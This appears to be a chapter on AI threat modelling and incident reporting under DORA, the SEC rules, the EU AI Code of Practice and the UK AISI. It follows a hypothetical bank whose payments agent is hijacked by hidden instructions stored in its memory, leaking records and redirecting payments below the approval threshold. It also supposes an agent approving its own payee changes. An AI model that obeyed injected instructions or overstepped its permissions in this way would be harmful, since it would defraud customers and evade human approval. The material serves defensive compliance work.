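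The payment firm could safely write that its assistant followed hidden instructions in 7 of 40 test documents, and that DORA's reporting form should ask for the model version. It would not need to name the assistant or quote the instructions. The firm could offer to show officials that evidence privately if they needed it. It should also check the comments, tracked changes and attachments in the document it sends, because a test invoice left in an appendix could reveal what the firm had removed from the text.

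## How can one threat model supply all these reports?

A company that keeps an up-to-date threat model of each AI system can take many of the facts for its reports from it. The authorities apply different tests, but they mostly ask the same questions about what the system could reach, what went wrong, who was harmed and which defences failed. The company must still decide separately under each law whether to report. Keeping a single threat model is a proposal, since none of these laws requires one, but many of the records it would supply are compulsory.

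Suppose the German bank from the earlier examples rents an AI agent from its American developer in 2027. The agent answers business customers' questions about payments. It reads their messages, opens their account records and corrects the details of the people and companies they pay. It also keeps notes for later conversations in a memory on the developer's servers.

### Building the threat model

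The bank's threat model covers seven questions. A real one would have dozens of entries under each, but a few are enough to show the idea.

| Element | Question | Entries for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | What would it hurt to lose? | Account records; the agent's password for the payment system; its permission to change payees; the model's weights and training data, which the developer holds |
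| Sources of harm | Who or what could cause it? | Fraudsters; a dishonest employee; the agent itself |
| Routes | How could it happen? | Someone hides instructions in a message that the agent reads |
| Effects | How bad could it get? | Theft of all 60,000 business customers' records; €5 million in misdirected payments |
| Controls | What stands in the way? | An employee must approve payee changes that affect payments above €50,000 |
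| Detection signals | What would staff notice? | The agent opens the records of a customer it is not serving |
| Uncertainty | What does the bank not know? | Whether the next version of the model will resist hidden instructions as well as this one |

Security teams usually list data and passwords, but an agent's permissions need their own entries. If the bank's agent could read payees' details but not change them, a fraudster who took control of it could steal information but not redirect payments. The bank should list every action the agent can take and check whether its job requires each one.

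The threat model needs only a general description of each attack route. For example, "instructions hidden in customer messages" is enough for a manager or supervisor. The exact wording that worked against the agent in a test belongs in a restricted file, because a threat model used for several reports will have many readers.

The agent is on the list of sources because it could do damage without an attacker, for example by approving its own payee changes to clear a backlog. The Code of Practice has a useful checklist for this kind of harm. In it, Samwald and colleagues separate what a model can do from what it tends to do and from the circumstances in which it works. The tendencies include disregarding legal duties, colluding with other models and resisting changes to its goals. The circumstances include its access to tools and how closely people supervise it. The checklist is meant for developers,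 but a bank can go through it in an afternoon.

The bank can't describe how the developer protects the weights, and the developer may not know which records the bank lets the agent open. So each company needs its own threat model, plus a shared page about the connection between them. The page would list the model version, the agent's tools, who holds which logs, and whom to call outside office hours.

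Evidence from aviation suggests that combining two partial views is worthwhile. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7 percent of the reports and added information to another 7 percent that duplicated reports from other sources.

The developer's threat model also has to cover more than attacks on its own systems. For example, the Code requires the developer to analyse the danger of a customer using a model to help build a biological weapon, even though this involves no break-in. Samwald and colleagues call the exercise "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity.

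### Finding what is missing

People tend to list the attacks they have already heard about. Two established aids can help them find others.

STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers devised in 1999, is a set of six questions about each part of a system and each connection between parts. Could someone impersonate another person, tamper with data, deny having done something, obtain information, stop the service, or gain powers they should not have? If the bank asked about tampering for every place where the agent stores text, it would notice the agent's memory, which its first draft leaves out. STRIDE covers a whole system well, but it was designed with attackers in mind and has no question about an agent that misbehaves on its own.

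ATLAS is a free catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government. It describes techniques that attackers have used against AI systems or that researchers have demonstrated, along with case studies. This adds the knowledge of real attacks that STRIDE lacks. Each technique has its own code, so the bank and the developer can check that they mean the same attack. Its weakness is that MITRE can add a technique only after it becomes known.

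Supervisors have begun to recommend threat modelling. The European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks from frontier AI* (2026) gives threat modelling for critical systems as an example of basic secure design, and suggests that firms could later use AI to help with it. An old threat model can be misleading, so the bank should review its entries whenever the agent gets a new tool, permission or model version.

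Recording how far each danger has developed also helps. Wei and Heim add a stage between a weakness and a near miss, when the weakness is exposed to the outside world. They were not writing about attacks on AI systems, but the stage fits the bank's agent, whose weaknesses are exposed when the bank connects it to customers' messages.

### Where each part of the threat model goes

The table shows how the two companies could use each element. The AI Office column lists what signatories of the Code have promised. The law requires the items under DORA and the SEC unless marked as proposals, and everything for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a proposal.

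| Element | AI Office (Code) | DORA (law) | SEC (law) | AISI briefing (proposal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | Register of devices that store the weights | Inventory of technology assets | Proposal: list of assets whose loss could be material | Model version and its tools |
| Sources of harm | Security Goal | Assessment of threats to business functions | Annual account of how the company assesses material cyber risks | Type of attacker or unwanted behaviour |
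| Routes | Risk scenarios behind the Model Report | Map of how systems and suppliers depend on one another | Risk factors, in general terms | Enough detail to repeat the test |
| Effects | Estimates of probability and severity in the Model Report | Business impact analysis. Proposal: incident thresholds worked out in advance | Proposal: draft materiality analysis | What happened, or nearly did |
| Controls | Security measures, and how they meet the Security Goal | Protective measures | Annual account of what managers and the board do | Which safeguards were on |
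| Detection signals | Monitoring after release | Detection of unusual activity | Proposal: rule for when engineers must call the lawyers | Signals that came late or not at all |
| Uncertainty | Conditions under which the case for accepting the risk would fail | Record of the risks the firm has accepted | Facts still missing from a Form 8-K | Questions for AISI's researchers |

A company that has not signed the Code would need similar records to comply with Article 55 of the AI Act.

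Working out thresholds in advance probably saves the most time. The bank can calculate that 10 percent of its 60,000 business customers is 6,000. The developer's finance staff can estimate how long the agent could be out of service before the lost sales would matter to investors. The classification and the materiality decision still depend on what happens in the incident, so a draft can only speed them up.

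The annual SEC disclosure needs very little of this detail, but AISI's researchers would want the exact version, the test conditions and the alarms that failed.

### A compromised agent, hour by hour

On Friday 4 June 2027, at 11 am Frankfurt time, a fraudster with an ordinary business account sends the agent a message containing hidden instructions. The agent copies them into its memory and follows them in conversations with other customers. Over the next four days, it sends 1,900 customers' records to an outside address and changes the details of 14 payees. Each change affects a payment below €50,000, so no employee has to approve it. The customers unknowingly pay the fraudster €640,000 in total.

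The bank has shares listed in New York, and the ECB supervises it directly. The developer has shares on Nasdaq and has signed the Code. Its model is in the AI Act's systemic-risk class.

| Frankfurt time | What the bank knows | What the developer knows | Duties and reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June, 9 am | An analyst confirms an alarm: the agent is opening the wrong customers' records | Nothing | The bank's 24-hour limit under DORA starts |
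| 9.30 am | It switches the agent off, saves its logs and calls the developer | A customer suspects a problem; it saves the agent's memory | The developer must help, under its contract |
| Noon | 1,900 records and €640,000 are gone | It has not yet read the memory | The bank's 72 hours to notify the data-protection authority start; it begins warning customers |
| 1 pm | The incident is major, because of its length and cost | The bank's first figures | The bank's DORA deadline is now 5 pm |
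| 4 pm | The cause is still unclear | No more than at 1 pm | The bank sends its initial notification to BaFin, the German financial supervisor, which forwards it to the ECB and passes details to EBA |
| 6 pm | The developer tells it about the hidden text | It has found the text and suspects that its model contributed | The developer's five days under the Code start and end on Sunday 13 June |
| 9 pm | Other firms may be affected | The same text is in the agents of an insurer and a payment firm | The developer warns both firms; each must now check its own duties under DORA |
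| Wednesday 9 June, 10 am | The loss is tiny beside its annual profit of €2 billion | Customers are starting to suspend the agent | The bank decides that the news is not price-sensitive, so it files no Form 6-K |
| Thursday 10 June, 5 pm | It can reconstruct most of the attack | 30 large customers have suspended the agent; expected lost sales are $500 million | The developer decides that the incident is material; its Form 8-K is due on Wednesday 16 June |
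| Friday 11 June, 11 am | The full list of affected customers | It is still testing a fix | The bank notifies the data-protection authority, due at noon, and sends BaFin its intermediate report, due at 4 pm |
| Friday 11 June, 3 pm | No change | How the text got into the memory | The developer sends its initial report to the AI Office |
| Monday 14 June, 2 pm | No change | The fix works in tests | The developer briefs AISI voluntarily |
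| Wednesday 16 June, 10 pm | It reads the developer's filing | Investors know | The developer files its Form 8-K |

Neither company has to file a report under the AI Act's high-risk rules, because answering questions about payments is not on the high-risk list. The developer may have further duties under general EU cybersecurity law, depending on how it runs its service.

The developer's duty to report to the SEC depends on where the agent's memory was stored. The fraudster changed data on the developer's servers, so the developer had a cybersecurity incident as the SEC defines it. If the bank had kept the memory on its computers, the developer could have argued that it did not have to file, because only another company's systems were in danger.

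The bank may have to reconsider its silence on 16 June. If journalists identify the bank as the victim and large customers start to leave, the news could become price-sensitive after all, and the bank would have to publish it in both countries.

### Which facts the companies can use again

Some facts can go into nearly every report without changes:

- **Times:** the agent followed the fraudster's instructions from 11 am on 4 June to 9.30 am on 8 June, more than 94 hours
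- **Harm:** 1,900 records and €640,000
- **System:** the model version, the agent's tools and its permissions
- **Response:** when the bank switched the agent off, whom the companies warned and what they changed

Each company has to get some of these details from the other. The bank needs the model version for its report to BaFin, and the developer needs the bank's figures to describe the harm in its report to the AI Office. The Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) allows signatories to redact incident reports where other EU laws require it, so the developer can leave out customers' names and still explain what happened.

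The companies cannot reuse their conclusions in the same way, because "major", "material" and "reasonably likely to have contributed" are different legal tests. The bank's conclusion under one test is not evidence for the developer's conclusion under another.

### Where a threat model can mislead

The entry for possible effects in the bank's threat model covers all 60,000 business customers. If an employee copied that number into the first notification, the bank would overstate the theft about thirtyfold. Because a threat model contains predictions and an incident report has to describe what happened, the bank should mark each statement in a report as observed, estimated or unknown, and support the observed ones with logs. Both the Code and Form 8-K let a company say that it does not have some of the information yet.

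A prediction can also lead investigators to stop too early. The bank expected hidden instructions to affect only the conversation in which they arrived. Staff who relied on that prediction might close the fraudster's account and switch the agent back on with the instructions still in its memory. One investigator should therefore work from the logs without reading the threat model first.

Different thresholds cause a different kind of mistake. The same theft is major under DORA, probably immaterial to the bank's shareholders and material to the developer's. If the bank's security software labels it "severity 2", somebody may assume that this rating is enough for all three tests. It is safer to record the number of customers and countries affected, the duration in hours and the cost in euros, and to apply each legal test to those figures. This prevents confusion, but only legislators can reduce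 the number of tests.

### When two reports disagree

On Tuesday afternoon, the bank might tell BaFin that a fault in its supplier's model caused the incident. On Friday, the developer might tell the AI Office that the bank had given the agent too much freedom. Both would be partly right, but each would have a financial reason to blame the other, because the company at fault may have to repay the €640,000. BaFin and the AI Office do not automatically see each other's reports, but a court could later compare them.

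The companies can avoid many of these conflicts by keeping a shared chronology. Each entry would give the time, the source and whether the fact is confirmed, suspected or disproved. Each company would then draw its own conclusions about the cause. The companies should not agree on a shared account of who was to blame, because that could look like an attempt to mislead the authorities. If new evidence contradicts an earlier report, the company that filed it should correct it in its next report and explain the change.

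Sharing facts means that, from Tuesday evening until the developer's filing eight days later, some of the bank's employees know something important about the developer that its investors do not. The bank should keep a list of these employees and forbid them to trade the developer's shares.

A company can also contradict itself by describing an attack as hypothetical in its annual report when its threat model records that the attack happened, which was the problem in the Unisys case. Someone should compare the two documents before each annual filing.

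### Keeping the threat model safe from attackers and in court

A thief could learn from a detailed threat model which permissions to aim for and which alarms to avoid, so the bank should keep the full version on a restricted system and prepare a shorter extract for each recipient. A developer has less freedom to shorten what it sends the AI Office, because signatories of the Code submit their Model Reports without redactions unless a national security law requires them. But the developer can leave passwords and working attack instructions out of the description of security measures that the Code calls for.

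Lawsuits are harder to prepare for. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. If the bank's engineers had rated hidden instructions as "likely" in January but postponed a better filter until the autumn, a customer's lawyer could use that rating to show that the bank had known about the danger.

American law protects confidential legal advice and some documents that a company prepares for a lawsuit, but a threat model that engineers use every week will rarely qualify. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach. The court found that the bank would have commissioned much the same report even without a lawsuit. A judge can limit who sees such a document, but the other side can still use it.

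Wei and Heim describe a similar problem in public reporting systems. Few systems are good at both helping people learn from failures and holding someone responsible for them, because people report less when they fear a fine. Engineers who expect to hear their own words in court may likewise write less frankly. There is no complete remedy, but keeping no records would be worse, since DORA requires many of them and the bank would struggle to explain their absence to a judge. The bank's best defence is to record its reasons along with its decisions, for example that it postponed the filter because employees were already approving large payments. That entry would also show the flaw in the bank's reasoning, which did not consider many smaller payments.

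### The EU's plan for a single entry point

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a single entry point, a portal that would pass each report to the right authorities. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many". ENISA would build and run the portal.

According to a presentation published by the Council of the EU, companies would have to use the portal for reports under five laws: DORA, the data-protection law GDPR, the cybersecurity directive NIS2, and laws on critical infrastructure and electronic identification. The AI Act is not among them. By the presentation's estimate, halving reporting costs would save the 160,000 organisations under NIS2 about €41.5 million a year. That is an average of only about €260 each, although organisations that have a serious incident would save more.

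In the example, the bank and the developer make six submissions by 16 June. The portal would handle the bank's two DORA reports and its data-protection notice. The developer would still write separately to the AI Office, the SEC and AISI.

As with DORA, the portal would not change what organisations must report under NIS2 or when, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Market participants quoted in *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* warn that financial firms' duties would not necessarily become simpler. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks lawmakers to go further by including the AI Act, requiring one template for all reports and fixing the inconsistent deadlines. A common template would help the bank more than a single portal, because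 gathering and checking the facts takes longer than sending them.

Several governments object to having the portal at EU level. In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden circulated the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that opponents consider the system complex and see possible risks to national security. The telecoms company Telefónica says in *Regulatory Simplification* that ENISA would need substantially more resources to run the portal.

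CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national internet domain registries, argues that a central portal would attract attackers and that one configuration error could affect everyone. It adds that most EU companies report in only one country, so an EU-level portal would mainly help companies from outside the EU. The German bank reports in only one country, so a German portal would serve it about as well as a European one. But a national portal would be less useful to a company that has to report in several countries.

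The Brussels Times reports that the national entry points member states prefer would come with an EU-level information point and rules to make notifications more uniform across borders. Lawmakers in the European Parliament presented a first draft report in July, according to *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package* (Tar, 2026). CENTR thought at the time that Parliament was inclined to keep the EU-level portal, so Parliament and the member states may disagree on this when talks begin in 2027.

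The AI Act amendments, which the Commission proposed on the same day as the portal, moved much faster. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that negotiators reached a deal in May after failing in April. The Council gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Lawmakers were trying to finish before 2 August, when the original high-risk rules would have started. They have no similar deadline for the portal, and under the member states' June draft, DORA reports would not move to it until at least 18 months after the new law takes effect. A bank that has an incident in June 2027 will therefore almost certainly still have to file its reports separately.
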